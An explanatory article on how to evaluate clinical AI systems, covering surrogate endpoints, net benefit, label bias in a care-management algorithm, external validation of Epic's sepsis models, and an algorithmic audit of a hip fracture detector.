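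It is often sensible to measure outcomes at several stages in one study. If a trial records only deaths and they do not fall, nobody can tell whether the alerts were wrong, staff ignored them or the treatment failed. *To warrant clinical adoption AI models require a multi-faceted implementation evaluation* reviewed 64 randomised trials of healthcare AI, 31 of which did not report a significant improvement in their primary outcome. Only six of the 64 reported on adoption, meaning whether people chose to use the system.

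### When a surrogate is valid

A surrogate is valid when a treatment's effect on it reliably predicts the treatment's effect on the patient outcome. A correlation between the surrogate and the outcome is not enough. For example, patients with more abnormal heartbeats may die sooner, but if heart damage causes both, suppressing the abnormal beats would not save them.

European guidelines accept a surrogate based on biological plausibility and empirical evidence, according to *Addressing clinical uncertainties in ATMP reimbursement*. The evidence should come from randomised trials because, as *Survival and Surrogate Biomarkers in Interventional Oncology Trials* explains, a patient's initial health can influence the choice of treatment outside a trial, as well as the surrogate and the outcome.

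Researchers therefore gather many trials and compare each treatment's effect on the surrogate with its effect on the patient outcome. *Uncertain magnitude of benefit of early second-generation androgen receptor antagonist treatment* gives the cut-offs that a German institute for assessing treatments applies to the correlation between these effects. The institute considers a surrogate highly reliable if the lower limit of the correlation's 95% confidence interval is at least 0.85, invalid if the upper limit is no more than 0.70, and uncertain otherwise. According to the paper, researchers should repeat the check for each class of drug.

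Some surrogates have been through this process. *Use of surrogate endpoints in health technology assessment and reimbursement of treatments* reports that a research consortium pooled trials to validate the rate of kidney function decline as a surrogate. Many other surrogates have a poor record. The prostate cancer paper cites a review in which only 14% of cancer drugs approved on surrogate endpoints later showed longer survival.

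Too few trials of clinical AI have measured patient outcomes to check most of its surrogates this way. Developers can instead rely on trials of the treatment. If those trials have shown that treating a condition early saves lives, more early treatment is a reasonable surrogate for a system that leads to it. But the extra patients the system finds may have milder disease than those in the treatment trials and may benefit less.

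### The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial

The heart drugs from the previous section are the standard example of a surrogate that failed. After a heart attack, people with frequent extra beats from the lower chambers of the heart are at higher risk of sudden death. The three drugs, encainide, flecainide and moricizine, suppress these beats, so they seemed likely to prevent deaths.

The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial tested this from June 1987 at 27 centres. According to the American College of Cardiology's *The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial* (2010), participants had survived a heart attack between six days and two years earlier and had at least six extra beats an hour. Veeva's *Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial*, a copy of the trial's registry record, reports that patients first took the drugs openly, and only those who responded went on to the randomised comparison with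 placebo. The drugs had therefore already worked, judged by the surrogate, in every patient who was randomised.

NEJM Journal Watch (1991) reports the total deaths among patients taking encainide, flecainide or placebo after an average of ten months. The causes of death make the drugs look even worse.

| | Encainide or flecainide (755 patients) | Placebo (743 patients) |
|---|---|---|
| Deaths from arrhythmia | 43 | 16 |
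| Other cardiac deaths | 17 | 5 |
| Non-cardiac deaths | 3 | 5 |
| All deaths | 63 (8.3%) | 26 (3.5%) |

Encainide and flecainide caused roughly five extra deaths for every 100 patients who took them, mostly from arrhythmia. The investigators stopped testing both drugs in April 1989. They continued testing moricizine until August 1991, when they stopped that too because of excess deaths.

A surrogate can fail because it doesn't cause the outcome, or because the treatment also harms patients in some other way. The investigators could not say how these drugs killed people, but they did not need to know that to stop using them. Even a trial that counted fainting, heart failure, angina and non-fatal heart attacks, but not deaths, would have missed the danger, because the two groups had similar rates of these events.

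*Flecainide in Structural Heart Disease* (2026) argues that doctors have wrongly extended this result to patients with other heart conditions, whom the trial never enrolled. Evidence against a surrogate, like evidence for it, is specific to the treatment and population studied.

An AI system that finds more tumours could fail in similar ways. Some of the extra tumours might never have harmed the patient, and the resulting biopsies and operations can cause harm. Trials of AI in mammography and colonoscopy often count the cancers or polyps found, so they have this problem.

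### Net benefit

Many studies can only compare a system's output with labels. They can still take account of how much each kind of error matters by calculating net benefit:

net benefit = TP/*n* − (FP/*n*) × *p*/(1 − *p*)

Here TP and FP are the numbers of true and false positives, *n* is the number of patients and *p* is the risk at which one would treat. *A simple, step-by-step guide to interpreting decision curve analysis* (Vickers, van Calster and Steyerberg, 2019) explains the last term with a doctor who would do no more than ten biopsies to find one aggressive prostate cancer. Her *p* is 10%, the same as the cut-off discussed earlier for ADNEX, the ovarian tumour model. Since 0.1/0.9 is one ninth, nine false positives cancel out one true positive.

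Take two invented models that give yes-or-no answers for 1,000 patients, 100 of whom have the disease. Model A finds 80 of the cases and raises 180 false positives. Model B finds 50 and raises 20. Model A classifies 800 patients correctly and model B 930, so their accuracies are 80% and 93%. At a *p* of 10%, the net benefits are:

- model A: 80/1,000 − (180/1,000) × 1/9 = 0.060
- model B: 50/1,000 − (20/1,000) × 1/9 = 0.048

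The less accurate model is better because it finds 30 more cases, and its 160 extra false positives offset only about 18 of them. The difference of 0.012 is equivalent to finding 12 more cases per 1,000 patients with no extra false positives.

Changing *p* can reverse the ranking. Treating everyone and treating no one are also options, and a useful model has to beat both.

| Risk at which one would treat | Model A | Model B | Treat everyone | Treat no one |
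|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 0.071 | 0.049 | 0.053 | 0 |
| 10% | 0.060 | 0.048 | 0 | 0 |
| 20% | 0.035 | 0.045 | −0.125 | 0 |

Model B overtakes model A at a *p* of about 16%. At 5%, model B is worse than treating everyone without a model, despite its 93% accuracy. Researchers usually plot net benefit over a range of reasonable values, because doctors and patients disagree about *p*.

The choice of *p* should reflect how well the treatment works. Vickers and colleagues imagine a drug that cuts the risk of a heart attack by a tenth and causes a serious side effect in 1% of people. If the two events are equally bad, the drug is worth taking only if the risk of a heart attack is 10% or more, since a tenth of 10% is 1%. If the drug cut the risk by a fifth, the threshold would fall to 5%.

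Van Calster and colleagues tested the ADNEX model on 894 women, 434 of whom had a malignant tumour. At a threshold of 10%, it flagged 414 of the cancers and 164 benign tumours, for a net benefit of 0.44. Giving all the women advanced surgery would have a net benefit of about 0.43. The model's small gain is equivalent to sparing about 13 in every 100 women an unnecessary advanced operation without missing any cancers.

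The same paper shows why accuracy is a poor target. When the team adjusted ADNEX's predicted risks to fit the new patients, calibration improved but accuracy at the 10% threshold got worse. Anyone choosing between the two versions by accuracy would have kept the original, even though its risk estimates were worse.

Net benefit is still among the weakest outcomes to measure. It adds a judgement about the value of each decision, but it does not measure whether patients actually benefited. It also depends on the label, and a badly chosen label can make a harmful system look good.

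### When the label measures the wrong thing

The best-known example is an American algorithm that health systems used to select patients for "high-risk care management" programmes, which give people with complex needs more attention from nurses and more appointments. Its makers wanted to predict need for care, and they trained it to predict the cost of each patient's care over the following year as a proxy. This was standard practice in the industry and had some logic, since sicker people generally cost more.

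Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues (2019), in *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm*, compared the scores of 6,079 Black and 43,539 White patients at a large academic hospital with their later costs and health. The hospital automatically put patients above the 97th percentile forward for the programme and asked primary care doctors to consider those above the 55th.

The algorithm looked fair when judged by cost, since Black patients with the median score went on to cost $5,147 and White patients $4,995. But at the 97th percentile, Black patients had 4.8 chronic conditions on average, compared with 3.8 for White patients. Black patients also had less well controlled blood pressure and diabetes than White patients with the same score. They cost about $1,800 a year less than White patients with the same number of conditions, partly because they faced more barriers to getting care. The algorithm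 therefore underestimated Black patients' needs relative to those of White patients, even though it predicted cost accurately and did not use race as an input.

The team simulated a fairer selection by replacing healthier White patients above the cut-off with sicker Black patients below it until patients at the cut-off were equally sick in both groups. This raised the share of Black patients among those automatically selected from 17.7% to 46.5%.

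They also trained three new models on the same kind of data, changing only the label. The 3% of patients ranked highest differed between the models.

| Label | Share of all costs in the top 3% | Share of all active chronic conditions in the top 3% | Black patients in the top 3% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total cost | 16.5% | 10.5% | 14.1% |
| Avoidable cost, from emergencies and hospital stays | 14.2% | 13.0% | 21.0% |
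| Active chronic conditions | 12.1% | 14.8% | 26.7% |

All three models predicted all three outcomes reasonably well, so it was hard to tell from conventional performance figures that the choice of label would nearly double the number of Black patients selected. Doctors' discretion corrected only a small part of the problem. Of the patients who entered the programme, 19.2% were Black, compared with the 18.3% expected if the hospital had chosen at random among patients with similar scores.

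The manufacturer then repeated the analysis on about 3.7 million patients nationally. At the same scores, Black patients had 48,772 more active chronic conditions than White patients. A new label that combined predicted health with predicted cost reduced the excess by 84%, to 7,758. According to *Dissecting algorithmic bias*, SCAN Health Plan's slides about the study, the software reaches 70 million patients a year in the United States.

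These calculations show whom each label would select, but not whether the people selected became healthier. The number of chronic conditions is also an imperfect label, because a patient who rarely sees a doctor may have unrecorded diseases. And the approach assumes that the sickest patients gain most from the programme. If some are too ill for extra appointments to help, the hospital would do better to predict who will benefit, which usually requires a randomised trial.

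### Harms and results by patient group

A study that measures only benefits can make almost any system look worthwhile. The likely harms depend on what the system does, but a few are common enough that researchers should usually plan to count them.

Overdiagnosis means finding a disease that would never have troubled the patient. Vickers and colleagues put low-grade prostate cancer in this category. Overdiagnosis is hard to measure because nobody can tell which patients it has affected. A biopsy will confirm an overdiagnosed cancer, so the cancer counts as a true positive. Researchers can estimate how often overdiagnosis happens by following two randomised groups for years after screening ends. If the group with more early diagnoses still has more cancers in total at the end of follow-up, some of the extra cancers were probably harmless.

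Needless treatment is easier to count. A trial of a sepsis alert can record courses of antibiotics given to patients who turn out to have no infection, and a screening trial can record biopsies of benign tissue. Alert burden is the number of alerts, true or false, that each staff member receives. It matters even when no single false alert does harm, because staff who receive too many alerts may stop responding to any of them.

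Delay is easy to overlook, particularly with systems that reorder a queue. Suppose a radiologist has 100 scans waiting and reads one every six minutes, and ten of them show a bleed. In random order, a scan with a bleed waits about five hours on average. A triage tool moves 20 scans to the front, eight of them with bleeds. Those eight now wait about an hour on average, but the two that the tool missed wait about six hours, an hour longer than before. The average wait for all ten still falls from five hours to two, so a study should also report the longest waits to show the added delay for patients whom the tool misses.

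Overall results can look good even when the system works badly for one group, so researchers need to plan analyses by age, sex, ethnic group or other relevant characteristics. Van Calster and colleagues suggest checking calibration separately in groups chosen in advance. This check is only useful if the label is right, because the cost algorithm would have passed it if researchers had compared only predicted and actual costs.

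Estimates for small groups are also very uncertain. If a system finds 320 of 400 cases, its sensitivity is 80%, with a 95% confidence interval of about 76% to 84%. If it finds 16 of the 20 cases in a minority group, the sensitivity is again 80%, but the interval runs from about 56% to 94%, so the system could be missing nearly half the cases in that group. A more precise estimate for a small group requires recruiting more of its members.

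### When "no worse than usual care" is enough

If a system saves staff time, costs less, spares patients an unpleasant test or reaches people who would otherwise wait months, it may be enough to show that patients do no worse. This is a reasonable aim for software that replaces one of the two radiologists who read each mammogram, but not for a sepsis alert, which adds work and has little purpose unless patients do better.

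Researchers have to decide in advance how much worse an outcome would be acceptable. Suppose two radiologists find six cancers per 1,000 women, and a screening programme would tolerate a loss of 0.3 per 1,000 in exchange for the time saved. Over 100,000 women, that is 30 missed cancers, so the choice needs to be justified. The trial succeeds only if its confidence interval excludes any loss greater than 0.3 per 1,000. Finding "no significant difference" is much weaker evidence, because a small trial could easily miss a loss of one or two cancers per 1,000.

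Matching usual care also shows little if usual care doesn't help patients. The software might also find as many cancers as usual care does, but more of them harmless. Patients would then be worse off even though the totals were equal.

### Matching the endpoint to the intended use

The endpoint should follow from the decision the system is supposed to change. The same image-reading model could be used to move urgent scans up a queue or to choose which women come back for more tests, and each use would need a different study.

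| System | What it should change | Suitable main endpoint | Main harm to count |
|---|---|---|---|
| Triage tool | The order in which staff see cases | Time to treatment for urgent cases, then death or disability | Delay for urgent cases that it misses |
| Screening reader | Who returns for more tests | Cancers that appear after a clear result | Needless recalls and overdiagnosis |
| Risk score | Who receives a preventive action | The event that the action should prevent | Needless treatment and alert burden |
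| Text-generating adviser | What a patient or clinician does next | Whether the right action follows, then the patient's health | False reassurance and dangerous advice |

If staff soon read every scan anyway, a triage tool's sensitivity matters less than whether the minutes it saves make a difference to treatment. Having a scan read an hour sooner might greatly benefit a stroke patient but would not help someone with a slow-growing tumour.

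A screening reader has more influence over what happens to the patient, because a woman with a clear result may not return for years. *ESR Essentials*, guidance for radiologists, recommends endpoints such as the recall rate and the interval cancer rate. Interval cancers appear between screening rounds, so they include tumours that the reader missed. Their rate is closer to a patient outcome than the number of cancers found, and overdiagnosis does not inflate it, but it can take years to collect.

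A study of a risk score, such as one that predicts readmission to hospital, has to specify what staff will do for high-risk patients. Once staff act on the score, effective treatment will prevent some of the predicted readmissions, which makes correct predictions look false. The number of readmissions compared with a control group is then a better endpoint than the score's accuracy.

Text-generating advisers are the hardest to judge because they can produce almost any answer. *Accuracy and Effectiveness of AI-Powered Systems in Patient Counseling, Education, and Management* reviewed 39 studies in eye care. Its main outcome was the quality of the information, which studies judged against guidelines or experts' opinions, so they measured agreement with a label. A panel might rate an answer as accurate and complete, yet a patient with a detaching retina could still decide to wait after reading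 it. It would be better to measure whether people with urgent symptoms seek care in time and whether people with trivial ones stay at home. Researchers should also count dangerous answers separately, because the average rating can be good even when a few answers could blind someone.

### What to fix before the study starts

Researchers who choose their endpoint after seeing the data can nearly always find one that looks favourable. A protocol written beforehand prevents this if it is specific enough. For a trial of a sepsis alert, it would cover:

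- **Population.** For example, all adults on the general wards of ten hospitals, including those with missing blood tests. Leaving out the difficult cases would make the system look better than it will be in use.
- **Comparison.** Usual care at the same hospitals over the same period. If they already use a simple early-warning score, the alert has to improve on that and not on having nothing.
- **Endpoint.** One main outcome, such as death from any cause, with harms and lower rungs of the ladder as secondary outcomes. Death from sepsis would be a worse choice, because someone has to judge the cause and may know whether the alert was on.
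- **Time window.** Thirty days from admission, wherever the patient is by then. Counting only deaths in hospital would reward a system that led to earlier discharge.
- **Smallest difference that matters.** This largely determines the size of the trial. Detecting a fall in deaths from 10% to 8% takes about 6,400 patients, roughly a quarter of the number needed for a fall to 9%.
- **Stopping rule.** The results at which the trial will end early, for benefit or for harm, and the dates on which someone will check. If researchers look five times and stop at the first result that passes the usual 5% test, a useless system has about a 14% chance of appearing to work, so each look needs a stricter test.

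The heart drug trial shows why the rule has to include harm. Its investigators planned to randomise 4,400 patients, and nearly everyone involved expected the drugs to help. Because they monitored deaths during the trial, they could stop encainide and flecainide after randomising about 1,500 patients to those drugs or placebo.

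## Tests on recorded cases: external validation and error audits

The cheapest way to test a clinical AI system is to run it on past patients and compare its outputs with the labels. The test puts nobody at risk and can cover tens of thousands of patients in weeks. Researchers can also repeat it at different operating points, or gather enough examples of a rare condition to measure the system's performance on it. It makes sense to do this test first, because a system that performs badly on past patients is unlikely to help future ones. However, good agreement with the labels does not show that patients would benefit.

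### External validation and silent trials

Developers usually set aside some of their own cases to test a finished model. This guards against a model that has merely memorised its training data, but the test patients still come from the same hospital, with the same scanners and the same habits of ordering tests. External validation means testing the model on patients from a different place or time than those in its training data. They might be patients seen at the same hospital a year later, to check that the model still works, or patients in another city, to check that it works elsewhere.

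A test on stored records can make a model look better than it is, even when the records come from another hospital. Suppose a nurse takes blood at 9:00 and the laboratory reports the result at 10:30, but the result is stored with the time 9:00. In the test, the model would get the result an hour and a half earlier than it could on the ward.

A silent trial avoids this problem. The hospital runs the system on current patients, using only the data available at the time, and hides the output from the staff treating them. Hiding the output also keeps it from influencing the labels. Sepsis labels depend on what staff do, so visible alerts could prompt the cultures and antibiotics that later seem to confirm the alerts.

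It is hard to return to silent testing once a system is in use. Wong and colleagues (2026) would ideally have tested both versions of the Epic Sepsis Model silently, but the hospitals already depended on the alerts. They ran the first version silently while the second raised alerts, which may have made the second look more accurate. The share of patients with sepsis did not change significantly after the hospitals switched versions, so the switch probably had little effect on the labels.

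### The first version of the Epic model

Hundreds of American hospitals were already using the first version of Epic's sepsis prediction model when Wong and colleagues published their study in 2021. They examined 38,455 stays by 27,697 patients at the University of Michigan's hospital and found an AUC of 0.63. Epic's fact sheet listed an AUC of 0.76 to 0.83, according to Becker's Hospital Review's *Epic’s widely used sepsis prediction model performs worse than claimed, research finds*.

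With an alert at a score of 6 or more, the published counts give this table:

| | Sepsis | No sepsis | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alert | 843 | 6,128 | 6,971 |
| No alert | 1,709 | 29,775 | 31,484 |
| Total | 2,552 | 35,903 | 38,455 |

The model flagged 18% of all hospital stays but missed two thirds of the sepsis cases (sensitivity 33%). Only 12% of the flagged stays involved sepsis (the positive predictive value). The correct alerts were often of little use because staff had already given many of those patients antibiotics promptly. Only 183 alerts concerned a patient with sepsis whom staff had not treated promptly, so clinicians would have had to respond to 38 alerts to find one such patient.

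Epic's use of billing codes as labels explains part of the gap. Timing probably explains some of the rest. Becker's reports that the Michigan team discarded alerts that came after a clinician had intervened.

Malcom reports in *Epic sepsis model's ability to predict depends on hospital factors* that a later study of nine hospitals found the model did worse where sepsis, cancer and multiple illnesses were more common. A single AUC from Michigan was therefore a poor guide to other hospitals, but the model's average AUC was hardly higher. According to TechTarget, researchers at Northwell Health reviewed 22 external validations of Epic's prediction tools published up to August 2025 and found a mean AUC of 0.65 for the sepsis model.

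### Predicting sepsis or following the doctors

A sepsis model can get a good AUC by detecting signs that doctors already suspect sepsis. Suppose a doctor suspects sepsis at 10:00 and orders a culture and antibiotics. The model's score jumps at 10:15 because of those orders, and the patient meets the formal criteria for sepsis at noon. A standard test would count the jump as a warning an hour and three quarters early, although the doctor already suspected sepsis before it.

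The first version of Epic's model was open to this problem because it used antibiotics as an input. Kamran, Tjandra and colleagues (2024) tested how much this mattered in *Evaluation of Sepsis Prediction Models before Onset of Treatment*. When they counted every score before patients met the sepsis criteria, the AUC was 0.62. When they counted only scores from before the first sign of treatment, it fell to 0.47, slightly worse than chance. According to 2 Minute Medicine's *Artificial intelligence prediction model demonstrates limited potential for early sepsis detection*, signs of treatment came before the patient met the criteria in 84.8% of sepsis cases, so a standard test of those cases includes time after clinicians had started to act.

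The result depends on the cut-off time. The University of Michigan's *Widely used AI tool for early sepsis detection* (2024) gives 53% for scores from before staff ordered a blood culture. With either cut-off, the model performed close to chance when a warning would have been most useful.

A less damaging explanation for some of the drop is that the record holds few measurements early in a stay, so any model would have less to work with. *Epic's AI sepsis model faces hurdles, study finds*, in Becker's Hospital Review, also reports Epic's reply that other organisations had published evidence of better patient outcomes with the model.

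One such study, by Cull and colleagues, found 44% lower odds of dying from sepsis in hospital after an alert based on the model came into use. Dutta, McMurry and colleagues (2026), in *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions*, consider this result highly prone to bias. Cull and colleagues compared patients before and after the change and used billing codes to identify those with sepsis. If the campaign made staff more aware of sepsis, they may have recorded more mild cases, which would have lowered the death rate even if nobody's treatment improved.

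The result from Kamran and colleagues undermines the claim that the first version gives early warning, which was the main reason to buy it. An alert that follows a doctor's suspicion could still do some good, for instance by prompting a pharmacist to prepare the drugs sooner.

### The second version

Epic has since replaced this model with a second version, but more than 100 healthcare organisations were still using the first in August 2025, compared with 95 using the second. Three evaluations published in 2026 tested the second version against the Sepsis-3 definition.

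| Study | Setting | AUC per hospital stay | Positive predictive value at about 60% sensitivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wong and colleagues | Four health systems, live alerts, local tuning | 0.82 to 0.92 | 13% to 26% |
| Dutta and colleagues | Nine hospitals, silent trial, local training | 0.89 | 20% |
| Tuttle and colleagues | Three hospitals, silent trial, no local tuning | 0.86 | 14.5% |

The improvement over the first version seems real. Wong and colleagues ran both versions on the same patients with the same labels, and the first version's AUC was only 0.65 to 0.84. Epic's own estimate for the second version, 0.83 to 0.86, was close to what outsiders found.

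These good results partly reflect local training. Dutta and colleagues trained the model on about 250,000 encounters from their own health system in 2023 and tested it there in 2024, so the validation was external only in time. Another hospital that trains its own copy will have a different model and can't assume these results apply to it.

Most alerts are still false. Dutta and colleagues found no threshold at which more than half of the flagged patients had sepsis. At the threshold with the best balance of sensitivity and specificity, the model would have flagged 21% of encounters, and about one in nine flagged patients had sepsis.

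The second version also seems to depend less on what doctors already suspect. When Wong and colleagues counted only scores from before clinicians first acted on a suspicion of sepsis, the AUC in the four health systems fell only slightly, to between 0.80 and 0.90. In the septic patients the model caught, its score typically passed the threshold 1.4 to 7.1 hours before clinicians acted, depending on the health system.

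Dutta and colleagues likewise report no significant loss of performance before clinicians recognised sepsis, but the way they defined onset weakens this evidence. They dated Sepsis-3 onset from the first qualifying culture or antibiotic, so their main analysis had already left out most scores from after those events. Leaving out scores from after the orders could hardly change the result. When they used the first lactate order as the cut-off, the AUC fell from 0.89 to 0.75. However, that analysis may have covered sicker patients, who are harder to rank, so the drop does not show that the model relied on doctors' actions.

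The same study shows how much an AUC depends on which patients are included and how sepsis is defined. About 68% of the encounters were emergency visits that ended without admission. Hardly any of those patients had sepsis, so they were easy to rank below septic patients. Among patients admitted from the emergency department, the AUC was 0.75. With the same model and patients, the AUC was 0.94 using the sepsis definition that American hospitals use for quality reporting and 0.85 using one designed for public health surveillance.

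Tuttle and colleagues found an even larger effect when they changed the unit of analysis. Analyses of whole stays use the highest score in the hours before a patient develops sepsis and leave out that patient's earlier false alarms. Short stays also make the model look more accurate. Half of the patients without sepsis left within 4.7 hours, which gave the model little time to raise a false alarm, while the median stay for septic patients was 6.8 days. When the team instead checked whether sepsis followed each score within eight hours, the AUC fell from 0.86 to 0.62, and there were 24 false alerts for every true one.

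That figure may not apply to hospitals that train the model locally. Dutta and colleagues got 0.84 for individual scores over the same eight hours. The calculations also differed, since the Tufts team averaged separate results for each hour of the stay. A hospital that wants to know how many alerts its nurses will see should count individual alerts in its own silent trial.

### A hip fracture model at two hospitals

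Fractures are easier to confirm than sepsis, so systems that detect them on images can be tested against more reliable labels. Oakden-Rayner, Gale and colleagues (2022), in *Validation and algorithmic audit of a deep learning system*, studied a model that detects hip fractures on X-rays. Its developers had trained it on 45,786 images from the Royal Adelaide Hospital in Australia, 4,861 of which showed a fracture.

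The team's main test used 200 hips with fractures and 200 without, all from emergency patients whose images had not been used to develop the model. The labels came from X-ray reports, later scans and surgical records, with at least six months of follow-up. The model had an AUC of 0.994, compared with 0.969 for five radiologists reading the same images. At the preset threshold of 0.62, it missed nine fractures and raised one false alarm, for a sensitivity of 95.5% and a specificity of 99.5%.

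The model's lead over the radiologists depends on how the analysis counts their uncertain answers. The radiologists could answer that a fracture was likely but that the patient needed another scan. The main analysis counted this as a missed fracture, which was reasonable because the system was meant to spare patients extra scans. But when the team also counted uncertain answers, the radiologists' AUC rose to 0.985, with a confidence interval that included the model's result.

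The team then tested the model on 81 images from Stanford University Medical Center in California, 40 of them with fractures. The AUC was 0.980, not significantly different from the Australian result. But at the same operating point, the model found only 30 of the 40 fractures, so its sensitivity dropped from 95.5% to 75.0%. The researchers considered it clinically unusable there at that setting.

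Both results are possible because many fractures at Stanford scored below 0.62 but above nearly all the healthy hips. Lowering the operating point to 0.0001 raised sensitivity to about 97% and reduced specificity to 87.8%.

With so few images, the estimates are imprecise, and the 95% confidence interval for 30 out of 40 runs from about 59% to 87%. Even the upper end is well below 95.5%, so chance is unlikely to explain the drop. The results at the new operating point are less certain, because the team chose that point after seeing the scores and measured its specificity on only 41 healthy hips.

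Lowering the operating point might also produce more false alarms. In the Australian emergency department, 14% of hips had a fracture, and about 94% of the hips the model flagged would be true cases. With the adjusted Stanford figures and the same 14%, only about 57% of flagged hips would be true cases. A hospital therefore needs its own labelled cases to choose an operating point and to find out how many false alarms it will produce.

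### Scoping and mapping an audit

External validation measures how often a system is wrong. An algorithmic audit is a structured search for the kinds of patient it gets wrong, the causes of those errors and their likely consequences. Liu, Glocker and colleagues (2022), in *The medical algorithmic audit*, describe a five-step procedure: scoping, mapping, artifact collection, testing and reflection. They adapted it from a framework that Raji and colleagues designed for organisations to audit their own AI, and used the hip fracture model as their example.

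The main aim of an error audit is to find failure modes, which are conditions under which the system errs repeatedly. Liu and colleagues also count a correct answer as an error if the system clearly reached it in a faulty way. For example, a system that recognises skin cancer by the ink marks surgeons draw around suspicious moles will be right about many patients but is likely to miss a cancer that nobody has marked.

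In the scoping step, auditors write down what the system is for and what benefits it should bring. The hip model was meant to detect fractures so that patients could be admitted under an orthopaedic team and have further scans if necessary. The hoped-for benefits included quicker surgery, fewer unnecessary scans and better recovery. Auditors also list any outcomes so serious that they should never happen, as hospitals already do for operations on the wrong limb.

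In mapping, the auditors first identify the people and data the audit will need. They then trace how data reach the model and what happens to the patient before and after it gives a result, using failure modes and effects analysis, an engineering method for asking how each part of a process could fail. For a model that reads hip X-rays, they might consider what happens if the X-ray is badly positioned, the patient has an old metal implant, or a tired doctor sends a patient home because the model found nothing.

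Such a list can get long, so the auditors give each risk a priority number. They rate how severe the harm would be, how often the failure is likely to occur and how easily staff would detect it in time, and then combine the ratings, usually by multiplying them. The hip auditors rated severity from 1, for no injury, to 4, for possible injury or death, and frequency from 1, for at most once in six months, to 4, for several times a day. They left out detection because staff could not easily notice most of the failures, so nearly all the detection ratings would have been the same.

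The number helps auditors decide what to investigate first, but it does not measure safety. If they multiply the two ratings, a failure that happens twice a year and might kill someone scores 4 × 1 = 4, and a harmless one that happens several times a day also scores 1 × 4 = 4, although the first is clearly less acceptable. The ratings are also subjective, and the list covers only the failures that somebody thought of. Liu and colleagues therefore advise against setting a score below which a risk counts as acceptable.

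### What auditors collect

Artifact collection means gathering the documents, data and software for the tests. The documents should include a description of the training data, a diagram of how the system handles each input, the model version and the results of earlier evaluations. Auditors have less need for the training data itself, because a model can make almost no errors on its training cases and still do badly on new patients. A good description of the data is also enough to show which groups the developer left out.

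Liu and colleagues think that auditors can get most of the benefit of access to a black-box system's code by submitting new cases and recording the outputs, though other researchers dispute this. They want developers to provide a way to submit cases, such as a web portal. Hospitals could then audit a product without its maker revealing any trade secrets.

Labels may be harder to get than access. After a hospital starts using a system, staff don't routinely check every result against a reference standard, particularly when the result is clear. Auditors may have to use complaints and reports of harm instead, which will miss errors that nobody noticed.

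### Three ways of testing

Liu and colleagues recommend exploratory error analysis, subgroup testing and adversarial testing. In exploratory error analysis, auditors look at every known error and try to work out what the cases have in common.

A radiologist did this for the hip model's ten errors in the main test and noticed that several of the patients had abnormal bones. The team went back through all 400 images and found six with Paget's disease, which distorts bone, or a severely deformed femoral head. The model had misread three of these six images, compared with 2.5% of all 400.

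Among its other errors, the model missed a badly displaced fracture that a person would be unlikely to miss. Heat maps suggested that the model relied on a curve along the inner edge of the bone, and in this image the broken pieces happened to form a similar curve. That might explain the mistake, but the researchers accept that they can conclude little from a single case.

Six patients are also far too few to establish an error rate. With three errors in six patients, the 95% confidence interval is about 12% to 88%. The estimate is probably too high, because the team defined the group after seeing that it contained errors. Oakden-Rayner and colleagues reply that an audit is meant to find possible problems, not to prove them statistically. This is a good answer as long as someone follows up on what the audit finds. If abnormal bones are equally common elsewhere, estimating the model's error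 rate on them to within ten percentage points would take about 6,400 images, so auditors would do better to search specifically for patients with these conditions.

Subgroup testing compares results between groups of patients. Some groups, such as men and women, are already in the data, but a specialist may have to label those that depend on the task. In the hip audit, a radiologist classified the fractures by location and by how far the bone had moved. The model did at least as well as the radiologists in every group except subtle fractures, where its AUC was 0.964 and theirs was 0.982. There were only nine subtle fractures, but doctors would most want help with these. The team could not compare ethnic groups because it had no data on ethnicity.

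Evaluations of the second Epic model also include subgroup tests. Wong and colleagues looked at age, sex, race and ethnicity and found no major differences beyond those expected from how common sepsis was in each group. Tuttle and colleagues' results show that a single threshold can still affect groups very differently.

| Age | Sepsis cases | Sensitivity | Specificity | AUC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
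| Under 34 | 54 | 35.2% | 99.2% | 0.87 |
| 34 to 69 | 445 | 58.9% | 91.1% | 0.86 |
| Over 69 | 550 | 67.1% | 67.8% | 0.75 |

At this threshold, the model missed about two thirds of the younger patients with sepsis and raised false alarms for nearly a third of the older patients without it. A hospital could consider different thresholds, but it would first need data on more than 54 younger patients with sepsis to choose one reliably.

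Checking many groups also produces false positives. If auditors test 20 groups at the usual 5% significance level and the system works equally well in all of them, they have a 64% chance of finding at least one apparent difference. Liu and colleagues advise confirming any finding in a larger sample.

Adversarial testing means giving the system difficult or altered inputs. DeGrave and colleagues did this with a model that detected COVID-19 on chest X-rays and showed that the position of the patient's shoulders and the left and right markers on the image could mislead it. Unlike a comparison of groups, this kind of test can isolate a cause because the auditor can change one feature of an image and keep everything else the same. The test does not show how often the problem will occur in practice.

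### Hidden subgroups

Some of the most important patient groups are not labelled in the data. Liu and colleagues describe a model that detects pneumothorax, a collapsed lung, on chest X-rays. Doctors often treat the condition with a chest drain, which is visible on the image. The model's AUC was 0.87 overall, but 0.94 for patients with a drain and only 0.77 for those without.

The model had learned to recognise the treatment, a drain, so it worked better on patients whose doctors had already found the problem than on those who still needed a diagnosis. Comparing its performance by sex or age would probably not have revealed this. Someone had to suspect that drains mattered and label the images that contained them.

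A hidden subgroup can distort a test at another hospital too. If most of that hospital's pneumothorax images also come from treated patients, external validation will repeat the misleading result. A large test set does not help unless it includes enough untreated patients and the evaluators analyse them separately.

Auditors can look for hidden subgroups by asking specialists what varies between patients, reviewing errors, or using software that sorts similar images into clusters. In one collection of brain scans, such software showed that the largest differences were between the sites that supplied the scans. A model trained on those scans might learn to recognise the site instead of the disease, especially if one site had supplied most of the sick patients. Standardising the images largely removed these differences.

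None of these methods guarantees success, because patients and images vary in too many ways to check them all. The hip auditors defined their fracture types carefully in advance, but noticed the problem with abnormal bones only when they looked at the errors.

### Deciding what to do

In the last step, reflection, the auditors compare the audit's results with the system's purpose and decide whether its use can continue. A developer can retrain the model on more examples of the cases it got wrong, change the operating point or restrict the instructions for use. A hospital usually can't change the model, but it can have a person check some or all of the outputs, stop using the system for certain patients or stop using it altogether.

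For the hip model, the auditors suggested more monitoring of patients with deformed bones. If that confirmed the problem, the model's intended use could exclude these patients. This works only if someone recognises the deformity before the model reads the image. A radiographer might notice a badly deformed hip, but no one can exclude a subgroup that is visible only in hindsight. Liu and colleagues also warn that exclusions could create a two-tier service, in which some patients get worse care because the system doesn't work for them.

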